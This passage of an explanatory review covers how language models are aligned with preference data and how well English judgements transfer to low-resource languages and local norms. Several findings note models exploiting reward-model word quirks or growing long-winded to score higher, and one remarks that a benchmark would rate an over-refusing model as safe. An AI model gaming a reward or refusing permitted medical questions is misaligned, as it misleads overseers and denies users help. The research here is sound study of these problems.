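# Aligning language models for communities with little preference data

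## How models learn from human judgements, and whose judgements are missing

Aligning a language model means training it to behave as some set of people wants. Companies that build chatbots use preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person judged better, to teach a model what a helpful answer looks like, when to refuse a request and how to handle sensitive subjects. Most of these judgements come from people working in English in a handful of countries. Hausa speakers, members of small cultures and specialised professionals use the same models, but few records exist of which answers they prefer, so models are rarely trained to behave as they want.

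### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next word. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes the resulting model as a fluent writer with a large store of compressed knowledge. It is not yet a good assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences.

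*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that later systems inherited. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team converted each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter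 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Nobody gives the reward model a correct score to imitate. It gets only pairs, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

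Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69 that a judge picks A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. If the dataset has no pairs judged by Hausa speakers, training does not fit the scores to their preferences, and the model scores Hausa answers by generalising from other people's choices.

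Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can read a reward off the language model itself, by comparing it with a frozen reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implicit reward is

$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \, \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

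Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. If one answer has doubled in probability and another has halved, the gap between their implicit rewards is β times the logarithm of 4. The full reward also has a term that depends only on the prompt, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. DPO puts this gap into the formula above and trains the model directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order.

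Reward models and DPO are both still standard methods; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches them in the same chapter. DPO needs less computing and engineering but just as much human judging, because both methods learn from pairs of responses that people have compared.

Developers can reduce the amount of human judging by letting a model do it. In the version Chalkidis describes, the preferred answer in each pair is one that a model wrote under stated objectives, which someone still has to choose, and the other answer was written without that guidance. Training examples written by a model are called synthetic data.

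### Who the judges are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. Even within this group, two people agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether outsiders shared the contractors' preferences, and found that a new set of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence of what people in Kano or Surabaya would prefer. The team acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

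That was in 2022, and it is hard to say how much has changed because developers now publish less. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly explain what annotators had to do, with little on how the companies selected and trained them or how their backgrounds might have shaped the data.

Open datasets offer a partial view. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public collection of human preferences, the multilingual part makes up 19.9% of the samples and covers 13 natural languages, all of them widely used, with Chinese the largest. Even French is scarce: *compar:IA* (2026) cites a French share of 1.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a major open set of chatbot conversations. The French government responded by running its own public comparison site, which has gathered several hundred thousand French prompts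 and interactions, but few language communities have a government that will do this for them.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) classifies Javanese, with 83 million speakers, and Hausa, with 77 million, as low-resource.

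The most convenient scale classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) sorted languages this way, and researchers still do. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, use the three tiers below. The 2023 paper puts languages under 0.01% in a separate fourth tier, "extremely low". The example shares come from *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark.

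| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | Czech (1.15%), Indonesian (1.10%) |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Korean (0.84%), Arabic (0.65%) |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Kyrgyz (0.013%), Tagalog (0.010%) |

The scale measures text on the web, which reflects wealth and habit more than population. Arabic has some 335 million speakers but sits a tier below Czech. Tagalog is close to the bottom because people in the Philippines write so much of their web content in English. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while languages of poorer countries have a small presence online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

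The scale also doesn't measure preference data, and a language can rank high on it and still have little such data. Indonesian, which has over 200 million speakers, counts as a high-resource language. Yet *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset as the first Indonesian preference collection across several domains to be written entirely by people. Most earlier Indonesian preference data was translated from English.

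### Three kinds of group

Speakers of under-served languages are the most obvious group whose judgements are missing. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, name the shortage of native-language preference data as one cause of weak safety. They add that most of the world's languages lack the large annotated datasets that alignment methods assume. *CAPO* (2025) lists four earlier projects that did build multilingual preference datasets, but reports that none had released them. It instead uses machine translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. These corrections record human judgements about translation, but they don't show which requests a speaker thinks a model should refuse.

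A small culture can have little preference data even when its language has plenty. Nigerian and Jamaican speakers of English share a language with the best-served users, but most of the judgements in the dataset come from other groups. When Lucas and colleagues tested guard models, which are separate classifiers that check text for harm, the strongest one was right 82.8% of the time on Standard American English and 67.1% on average across 50 other dialects. Collecting more English doesn't help such a group if the extra judgements come from the same people as before. Pooling the judgements makes the problem worse, because a reward model fitted to everyone's choices will end up close to the majority's preferences. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so they could not show where people disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when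 a text mostly affects a minority, developers might want to give that minority's preferences more weight, which requires knowing which judgements are theirs.

Professional judgements are also scarce. Any fluent English speaker can say which of two emails is more polite, but few people can say which of two drug doses is safe, and those people are busy. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, which is sensible but removes the hardest professional questions from the data. The rule was looser for languages, and contractors sometimes ran simple instructions through a translation service and judged the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* does use specialists for science and engineering questions and for code, but it has no separate subset for law.

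### Two aims that people confuse

A complaint that a model "isn't aligned" for some community can mean either of two things.

A shortage of preference data can mean that a community lacks protections everyone should have. For example, a model that refuses in English to explain how to build a weapon should also refuse in Javanese, and hardly anyone who speaks either language would disagree. The English data already contains the right answer, but the model doesn't apply it in Javanese.

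A lack of preference data can also mean that the model doesn't know the community's own norms. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which some people in Southeast Asia use as a slur against people of Asian descent whom they see as Westernised, meaning that they are yellow on the outside and white on the inside. A judge in Ohio would probably think the word just meant the fruit. The English data doesn't contain the right answer in this case, because nobody who knew the insult was asked about it.

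Lucas and colleagues make the same distinction between global harms, such as weapons instructions, and local ones, such as caste-based slurs, and want universal standards only for global harms. The distinction also affects how models should be tested, because a model should apply shared protections the same way in every language but adapt its behaviour where group norms differ. A test that rewards identical behaviour will give a model a lower score for following a local norm correctly.

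### How far research leans to English

Research on language model safety concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, although work on other languages also grew. Smaller languages were mostly studied in large groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 other languages. The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and on jailbreaking, which means using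 prompts to get around a model's refusals. Half of the English-only papers did not state that they studied English. The reviewers chose these venues because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse in the field, so the imbalance is probably worse elsewhere.

Lucas and colleagues searched more widely, from 2018 to October 2025, and judged that only 18 of 207 studies meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Their search terms required a word such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", so the share is low even among safety studies that set out to look beyond English. The search covered only publications in English, and Lucas and colleagues think this makes the share an overestimate. It could as easily be an underestimate, since a paper on safety in Indonesian may well be written in Indonesian.

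### Four views of the remedy

Researchers broadly agree that the gap exists but disagree about how to close it. Some hold that judgements collected in English can be applied to other languages, through translation or through cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another without any training there. Others would start from a small sample of the group's own judgements and either use training methods that need fewer pairs or add synthetic data modelled on the sample. A third group thinks the community should write the norms and control the data through participatory data collection, in which the people the data describes help decide what is collected, how, and for what use. Lucas and colleagues argue that alignment must begin in pretraining, because fine-tuning and preferences come too late to make up for what a model never learned about a language.

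## The view that judgements collected in English can be carried to other languages

Preference data is expensive because people have to make it one comparison at a time. If developers had to pay for it again in every language, most languages would never get any. Supporters of transfer think developers can reuse English judgements instead. Modern language models pretrain on text in many languages at once, and they end up representing a sentence and its translation with similar patterns of numbers. A reward model built on such a network learns from English comparisons which patterns go with good answers, and much the same patterns should appear when the answer is in Swahili.

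The argument is most convincing for qualities that have little to do with language. A summary that misses the point of an article is bad in Turkish as well as in English, and bomb-making instructions are just as dangerous in Bengali. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) explicitly assumed that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. They considered this a modest assumption, except for tasks that depend on culture.

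### Reusing a reward model

The simplest method is to train a reward model on judgements in one language and use it, unchanged, to align a model in another. Wu and colleagues tried this on summarisation and open-ended dialogue. For summarisation they had human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which gave them 30 combinations of source and target language. For dialogue they had enough data only in English, Spanish and Russian. They first fine-tuned a model on example answers in the target language, then applied the reward model from the other language through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. In best-of-n, the model writes several answers without further training, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

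Native or advanced speakers then compared the aligned model's answers with those of the model that had only been fine-tuned. A win rate of 50% would mean that alignment had not helped, and the best combinations passed 70%. Across all 30 summarisation combinations, with best-of-n and a larger language model as the judge, the average was 58.8%. Machine-translating the judgements and training a new reward model on them averaged 57.5%. The difference is small, but reuse also takes less work, since one reward model can serve any number of languages.

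Sometimes the foreign reward model even beat the native one. The team attributes this to quirks that every reward model picks up from its training data, such as giving high scores to certain words. A Spanish model can learn to exploit a Spanish reward model by using those words, but the words that an English reward model overrates rarely appear in Spanish answers. When the team tested this explanation, simple word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference fits the explanation but is too small to be decisive.

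English was most often the best source, but the team couldn't otherwise predict which languages would transfer well to which. Language family, grammar and the amount of training data all failed as predictors, and in one test, Vietnamese helped English most. The method still needs example answers in the target language for supervised fine-tuning. When the team used machine-translated examples instead, quality fell substantially, partly because their style differed from that of the originals.

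Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made the bolder claim that English is a *lingua franca* for reward modelling. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model on each version and compared the models on RewardBench, a standard English test of reward models, which they had also translated. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the English reward model and the target-language one. Both were versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

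| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

The English reward model had the higher average in every language tested, but in Korean and Chinese most of its gain came from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming, where the right answer doesn't depend on the language. Without that category, the English reward model would be behind in Chinese. Its safety gains were small, and it was much worse in ordinary Chinese chat. A second set of reward models, built on Qwen2.5, had the same weakness in Chinese chat.

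A more basic problem with the comparison is that it used no preferences from Korean speakers. The Korean reward model learned from machine translations of English pairs, and the test was a machine translation of an English benchmark. The result shows that original English data is better than a translated copy of it, but not that English judgements are better than Korean ones for users in Korea.

To find a cause, Hong and colleagues also gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far the five representations had collapsed into one another. English reward models stayed closest to the model they started from, while Korean ones collapsed the most. They concluded that training in English does the least damage to what the model has already learned about other languages. But errors in the translated data could do the same damage, so the collapse in the Korean models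 may be due more to the translation than to Korean itself.

They then used the reward models to pick good and bad answers for DPO training of a larger Qwen model. The English reward model did at least as well as the target-language one in all four languages. The Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points.

### Scoring foreign answers against an English prompt

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to score answers in languages for which they had no preference data. They kept the prompt in English and changed only the language of the answer:

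$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid g(x))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid g(x))} - \alpha |y|$$

Here y is an answer in, for example, Swahili, and g(x) is the English version of the Swahili prompt x, with an added instruction to reply in Swahili. The last term subtracts a penalty for length |y|, because models trained on preferences tend to become long-winded. The score is high when English preference training has made this Swahili answer more likely as a reply to the English prompt.

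The team started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been trained with DPO in English. They translated 3,000 English prompts, and the model wrote ten answers to each translated prompt. The formula scored all ten, and the team paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

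The English prompt matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the better of two answers by measuring how often each agreed with GPT-4o. With the English prompt, the scores agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 69% of pairs in Spanish, Russian, German and French. With the prompt in the answer's own language, agreement fell to between 54% and 57%. Translating the answer into English first gave 46% to 48%, which is below chance. A reward model trained on people's multilingual preferences reached 61% to 63%, so scoring with the English prompt was about as accurate.

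For lower-resource languages, the team measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Language | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.35% | 24.48% | 32.06% |
| Thai | 14.17% | 27.83% | 29.55% |
| Bengali | 4.35% | 10.23% | 14.09% |
| Swahili | 3.43% | 4.98% | 6.28% |

Every language improved without new human judgements. But Swahili gained less than three points while English gained nearly fifteen, so the gap between them almost doubled. One likely reason is that the model generates its own candidate answers. If all ten Swahili answers are poor, training can only teach it to prefer the least poor one. Some of the gain may also come from longer answers. In the main experiment, on English and four other well-resourced languages, correcting for answer length reduced the average gain from 12.7 points to 6.0. The figures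 in the table do not include this correction.

### Copying the gap between safe and unsafe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, applied transfer to safety alone. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation, starts from a simple measurement. Take a harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe one, and see how much more probable the model makes the safe answer:

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_s|} \log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|} \log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

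Here y_s is the safe answer and y_u the unsafe one. Dividing by length allows a fair comparison between a short refusal and a long set of harmful instructions. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic, 0.29 in Korean and 0.05 in Swahili, where the model scored the two answers almost equally. The rate of unsafe responses to the same requests mostly rose as the gap shrank: 9% in English, 15% in Arabic, 50% in Korean and 57% in Swahili.

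Training then pulls the gap in each language towards the English gap for the same request. For each pair, the quantity to make small is

$$\left( \beta \, RG_{\text{target}} - RG_{\text{English}} \right)^2 + \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. In the other term, h is the model's internal representation of the English prompt and h_ref is the same representation before training, so this term penalizes changes in how the model handles English. DPO trains the model to widen the gap on every pair, whereas this method trains it only to reach a target gap set for each pair.

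The team translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages with Google Translate, making 700 pairs including the originals. The results below are unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, a set of hand-translated harmful prompts. The team counted any response other than a meaningful refusal as unsafe.

| Language | Original Llama 3.1 | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
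| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

This is the best evidence for transfer as a way to extend shared protections. DPO with the same 700 pairs made almost no difference in Swahili, so the improvement came from the English target. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by using the Bengali gap as the target instead. The average unsafe-response rate across languages rose from 32% to 58%, because the model was now copying a language in which it was weak. The method also held up better than competing methods with cheaper, less accurate translation systems.

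The gains depend on how safe the model was to begin with. Gemma 2, which started out safer, improved only from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and conversation barely fell in either model, and some rose. But none of those tests measures over-refusal, and a model that refused every question about medicines would score as very safe on MultiJail.

### Making the reward model ignore language

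Low-resource languages usually have some ordinary text, even when nobody has labelled it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses that text to help carry English preference judgements to other languages. The method attaches two small output layers to one language model. The first is a normal reward layer, which learns from English preference pairs. The second, the critic, learns to distinguish English text from, say, Korean text using the model's internal representations. The language model is trained against the critic, which changes those representations until the critic can no longer tell the two languages apart. The reward layer then can't rely on language-specific features, so what it learned from English should apply to Korean.

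A theorem in the paper gives the reasoning behind this:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2} W_1$$

The reward model's error in the target language, ε_T, is at most its error in English, ε_S, plus a term that depends on how differently the model represents the two languages. In that term, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between nearby points. Preference training on English reduces ε_S, and training against the critic reduces the second term.

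The tests used Reddit questions about law and science and requests for simple explanations, with the English pairs machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. On Korean legal questions it rose from 60% to 68%, one point short of a reward model trained on labelled Korean pairs. But those Korean labels were translated English labels, so accuracy here again measures agreement with what English-speaking Reddit users liked. The theorem likewise assumes that speakers of both languages want the same thing, because it measures error in both languages against a single true reward.

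### Where reward models become unreliable

All of these methods need a reward signal that still works in other languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models on a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages, and every one did worse than in English. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average. Purpose-built reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models lost more than 8%, and in the worst cases more than 13%. Among the ten best models, scores fell by about 2 points on reasoning and about 6 on safety. This fits the pattern in the work of Hong and colleagues, where material with one right answer transfers best.

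The test was mild, because Gureja and colleagues classed all 23 languages as high- or medium-resource. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested lower-resource languages. These were Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India in which open reward models are often close to chance. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, a reward model that ranked the answers correctly in English and Hindi scored the unsafe answer in Bodo (−2.45) higher than the safe one (−3.64). Training on such scores would teach a model to give unsafe answers in Bodo.

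The remedy keeps the reward model unchanged and adds a few worked examples to its input before it scores an answer. The examples come from better-resourced languages of the region, such as Hindi or Bengali, chosen because a language model's internal representations of their text are similar to those of text in the target language. Each example is a pair of answers, one good and one bad.

Choosing which pairs to show is the hard part, so the team trained a small search model, called a retriever, to do it. For each labelled answer in Santali, for example, the system collects 25 good and 25 bad candidates in a related language and combines them into pairs. It then runs the reward model on the Santali answer with each pair placed in front. The best pair is the one that most raises the score of a good answer or most lowers the score of a bad one. The retriever learns to find such pairs for new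 answers.

Ghosal and colleagues have shown that, with the right prompting, much of what a reward model learned in English can be recovered in Santali. Adding selected examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on safety data from 43.8% to 67.9% in Santali, from 47.9% to 62.8% in Manipuri, from 54.3% to 64.3% in Bodo and from 62.5% to 77.7% in Odia. The choice of examples matters, since random ones barely helped in Santali and lowered accuracy in Odia.

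At 68% accuracy, the model still gets nearly one pair in three wrong, even though one answer in each pair is safe and the other isn't. It may still be accurate enough for training, since Wu and colleagues improved their models with reward models that were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on length. Ghosal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the scores but did not train a model with them, so the question is open for Santali. Their retriever also needs some labelled answers in the target language, although each label can be a simple mark of good or bad rather than a comparison between two answers to the same question.

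### Newer models

Results from 2026 suggest that better models have only partly removed the problem seen in the 2024 experiments, which used models far behind today's. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine base models, including models from the Qwen3 family, to reason in various languages. Transfer was strong among high- and medium-resource languages. For Swahili and Telugu it was weaker, and data in the language itself helped more. English was often not the best source language. For two of the Qwen3 models, for example, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Reasoning is the most favourable case for transfer, so weak transfer there suggests that other tasks will have problems too.

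Luxembourgish should also be a favourable case, because it is a small language whose close relatives have plenty of data, and most of its speakers know several of them. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) treats it as a practical upper limit for low-resource languages, and concludes that transfer is "powerful, but not self-sufficient". The study is about language technology in general rather than preferences. Lemofouet and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about safety from their review of 50 studies, finding that what a model learns in English does not transfer reliably.

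Researchers have kept using English preferences to build data for other languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali for its data. *CAPO* avoids cross-lingual alignment because it risks teaching models translationese, the stilted style of translated text. Its machine translations, which people had to correct, improved reward accuracy by 16% to 33%.

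A compromise is to use preference data mostly from other languages and collect a little in the target language. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) used preference data from several languages to train a model that adapts quickly to a language it hasn't seen. They then trained it on just 100 preference pairs in the target language, and win rates improved by up to 33.4% over other methods. The advantage held even when the target language was distant from those used in the first stage. If the result holds with pairs from native speakers, a few people from a community could provide the data it needs in an afternoon.

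### Whose preferences the model ends up with

Transfer carries over the preferences of whoever made the original judgements, and the methods cannot add anyone else's. *CroCo* (2026), which aligns multilingual models to a reward model without annotation in each language, acknowledges that its procedure would spread whatever the reward model encodes, including harmful preferences. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the English preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI models rather than people, so the Bengali model learned what those models rated highly in English.

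A developer wants judgements collected in English to carry over to other languages when they concern shared protections. Zhao and colleagues defend their method by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, and they are surely right about weapons instructions. They leave differences in values between cultures to later work, as do Yang and colleagues.

The same mechanism can do harm when norms are local. For example, "banana" is an insult in Southeast Asia, and a Malay training pair might contain one reply that repeats the insult and another that declines to. The English model would interpret the word as a fruit and score the two replies about equally, so its reward gap would be close to zero. Multilingual reward gap optimisation would then train the Malay gap towards zero as well. If the model had learned from Malay web text that the word can wound, this training would tend to weaken what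 it had learned.

Benchmarks can hide disagreement with English labels. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to check their translated test, Spanish speakers at first agreed with the English labels on only 80% of pairs. Most disagreements, across the three languages they checked, were over safety, where the speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and revised the labels. After this and some filtering, agreement in Spanish reached 98%. That seems fair for a question about hotwiring cars. But in a separate check, an Indonesian speaker and the English label disagreed about whether a model should explain how to prepare valerian or kava root for anxiety, and it is hard to see why the English label should be correct.

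## The view that a small sample from the group can be stretched far enough

With transfer, a model can only learn other people's preferences. Collecting tens of thousands of comparisons from the community itself would solve this, but few communities could provide that many. Some researchers therefore want to collect a few hundred judgements from the group and use methods designed for small datasets.

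The best argument for this view is that a modern model has little left to learn about a new group. InstructGPT needed rankings for about 33,000 prompts partly because it had to learn from them what a helpful answer was. A current model has already learned that, and its training text covers most countries to some degree. It still has to learn how the group differs from the people it already serves. A person's opinions are also correlated, so each judgement carries information about questions that nobody asked. Anyone who knows how a person answered ten questions about religion and family can make a decent guess at the eleventh. The gains that Lin and colleagues got from 100 preference pairs in a new language fit this argument.

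Some researchers train a model on many groups, so that it learns how groups tend to differ and needs only a few answers from a new group. Others run a small survey and have a language model turn the results into a large training set.

### Learning how groups differ

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small separate network that predicts what a given group will prefer. The network takes a list of examples from one group, each combining a question and one possible answer with the share of the group that chose that answer. If 40% of a country's respondents call climate change a very serious problem, the example consists of the number 0.40 and a vector that the language model produces from the text of the question and answer.

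To train the network, the team picks a group at random, say Germany, and splits its examples into two parts. The network gets the shares for one part and has to predict them for the other. The team adjusts the network to improve its predictions, picks another group and repeats. Training makes the following sum, averaged over many groups and many splits, as large as possible:

$$\sum_{j \in H} \log p_\theta \left( s_j \mid v_j, \, C \right)$$

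Here C is the set of examples that the network receives in full, and H is the set whose shares are hidden from it. The vector and true share of hidden example j are v_j and s_j, and θ denotes the network's adjustable weights. Because the group and the split change between steps, memorising German opinion doesn't help. The network has to learn how a few answers from any group predict the others.

Given a handful of examples from a group that was absent from training, such as Nigeria, the network predicts the shares for other questions without further training. A developer could use these predictions as a reward, for instance to choose the best of several answers, but the team tested only the predictions.

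The tests used surveys of 22 demographic groups in the United States and of 14 countries. A score of 1 means the predicted shares match the real ones exactly. With 15 or 20 example questions, depending on the language model, the method scored on average 7.1% higher than the next-best method for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. A reward model trained on the same few examples from one group did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning, possibly because it overfitted. For the American groups, putting the examples in the language model's prompt gave worse results than giving the model no information about the group.

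The team varied the number of examples for Nigeria. The network's score improved with fewer than ten examples. Fine-tuning and the reward model improved only slowly as the number grew, and prompting levelled off. The number of training groups also mattered. In one set of American tests, the network scored 0.920 after training on 40% of the groups and 0.946 after training on 80%.

Each of the 15 examples summarises the answers of a whole survey sample, so a community that wanted to supply them would first have to poll its members. A separate test on individuals is closer to a real shortage of data. The network saw 12 of a person's answers and predicted the other 18, and it did better than the alternatives across 15 survey topics.

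Different groups also answered the same survey questions, so the network could learn other countries' answers to a question before it predicted the Nigerian answer. It could not do this for a norm that only one community has. All the data was in English and multiple-choice, and Zhao, Dang and Grover acknowledge that the language of a survey may affect the results. These results don't show whether the method can predict which of two long Hausa answers a Hausa speaker would prefer.

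### From 205 people to 150,000 scenarios

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, and earlier benchmarks did not test Sri Lankan values in Sinhala. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) aims to supply both the values and the data, using a procedure that other countries could copy.

They began with 51 candidate values, from politeness to democracy. Most came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey. To find values those questionnaires miss, the team asked seven chatbots what Sri Lankans value, and added 15 of the suggestions. They then ran a 30-day online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English and received 205 responses. They kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed.

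Next, GPT-5-Mini sorted 73,068 English-language Sri Lankan news items from 2009 to 2023 and tagged 46,717 of them with a value. The same model turned the tagged items into about 150,000 one-sentence scenarios, each with a value and a short explanation of how the situation supports it. In one scenario for trustworthiness, officials have to account for their conduct after the public loses trust in them. Google Translate produced the Sinhala version, with a fixed glossary for the value names. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 tags and 100 scenarios and mostly agreed with one another.

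The team also built a benchmark of 1,000 questions. They adapted 491 from Sri Lankan school examinations, and a Gemini model wrote the other 509, which people then checked. Each question comes with two statements, and the model being tested must decide whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable.

The team fine-tuned models on 120,000 scenarios in each language and 50,000 general Sinhala instructions. They trained either all of a model's weights or only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that takes less compute. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark and the share of answers that did not fit the required format.

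| Model | Training on LKValues | English | Sinhala | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | none | 72.9% | 49.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | all weights | 92.5% | 80.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | LoRA | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.65% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | none | 72.6% | 56.3% | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | LoRA | 73.6% | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | none | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0.1% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | LoRA | 73.0% | 40.8% | 0.1% |
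| Gemma 4 31B | none | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0% |

The Qwen models improved a great deal in Sinhala. Some of the gain came from learning the answer format, since almost a fifth of the smaller model's answers were invalid before training.

Aya-Expanse got much worse. Muthugala and colleagues suspect the training recipe, a single pass over the data for every model. They also point out that the scenarios train a model to write explanations, while the benchmark tests whether it picks the right label. That mismatch is a plausible cause, because the fine-tuned Aya model wrote the best English explanations of those they compared. But a community that pays for such a dataset can't assume it will help whichever model people use.

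The last row is awkward for the whole approach, because Gemma 4 beat every fine-tuned model with no LKValues training. It is several times larger, but the questions also require little knowledge of Sri Lanka. In one, a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and you can either spread a rumour in return or talk to them calmly in private. To answer that, a model needs only good Sinhala and a grasp of ordinary decency. The team doesn't claim that the values are unique to Sri Lanka, only that the benchmark tests them in a Sri Lankan setting. The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that a model can learn to apply widely shared values in Sinhala than that it has learned local norms.

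### What 205 respondents can support

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p endorse a value, the margin of error is

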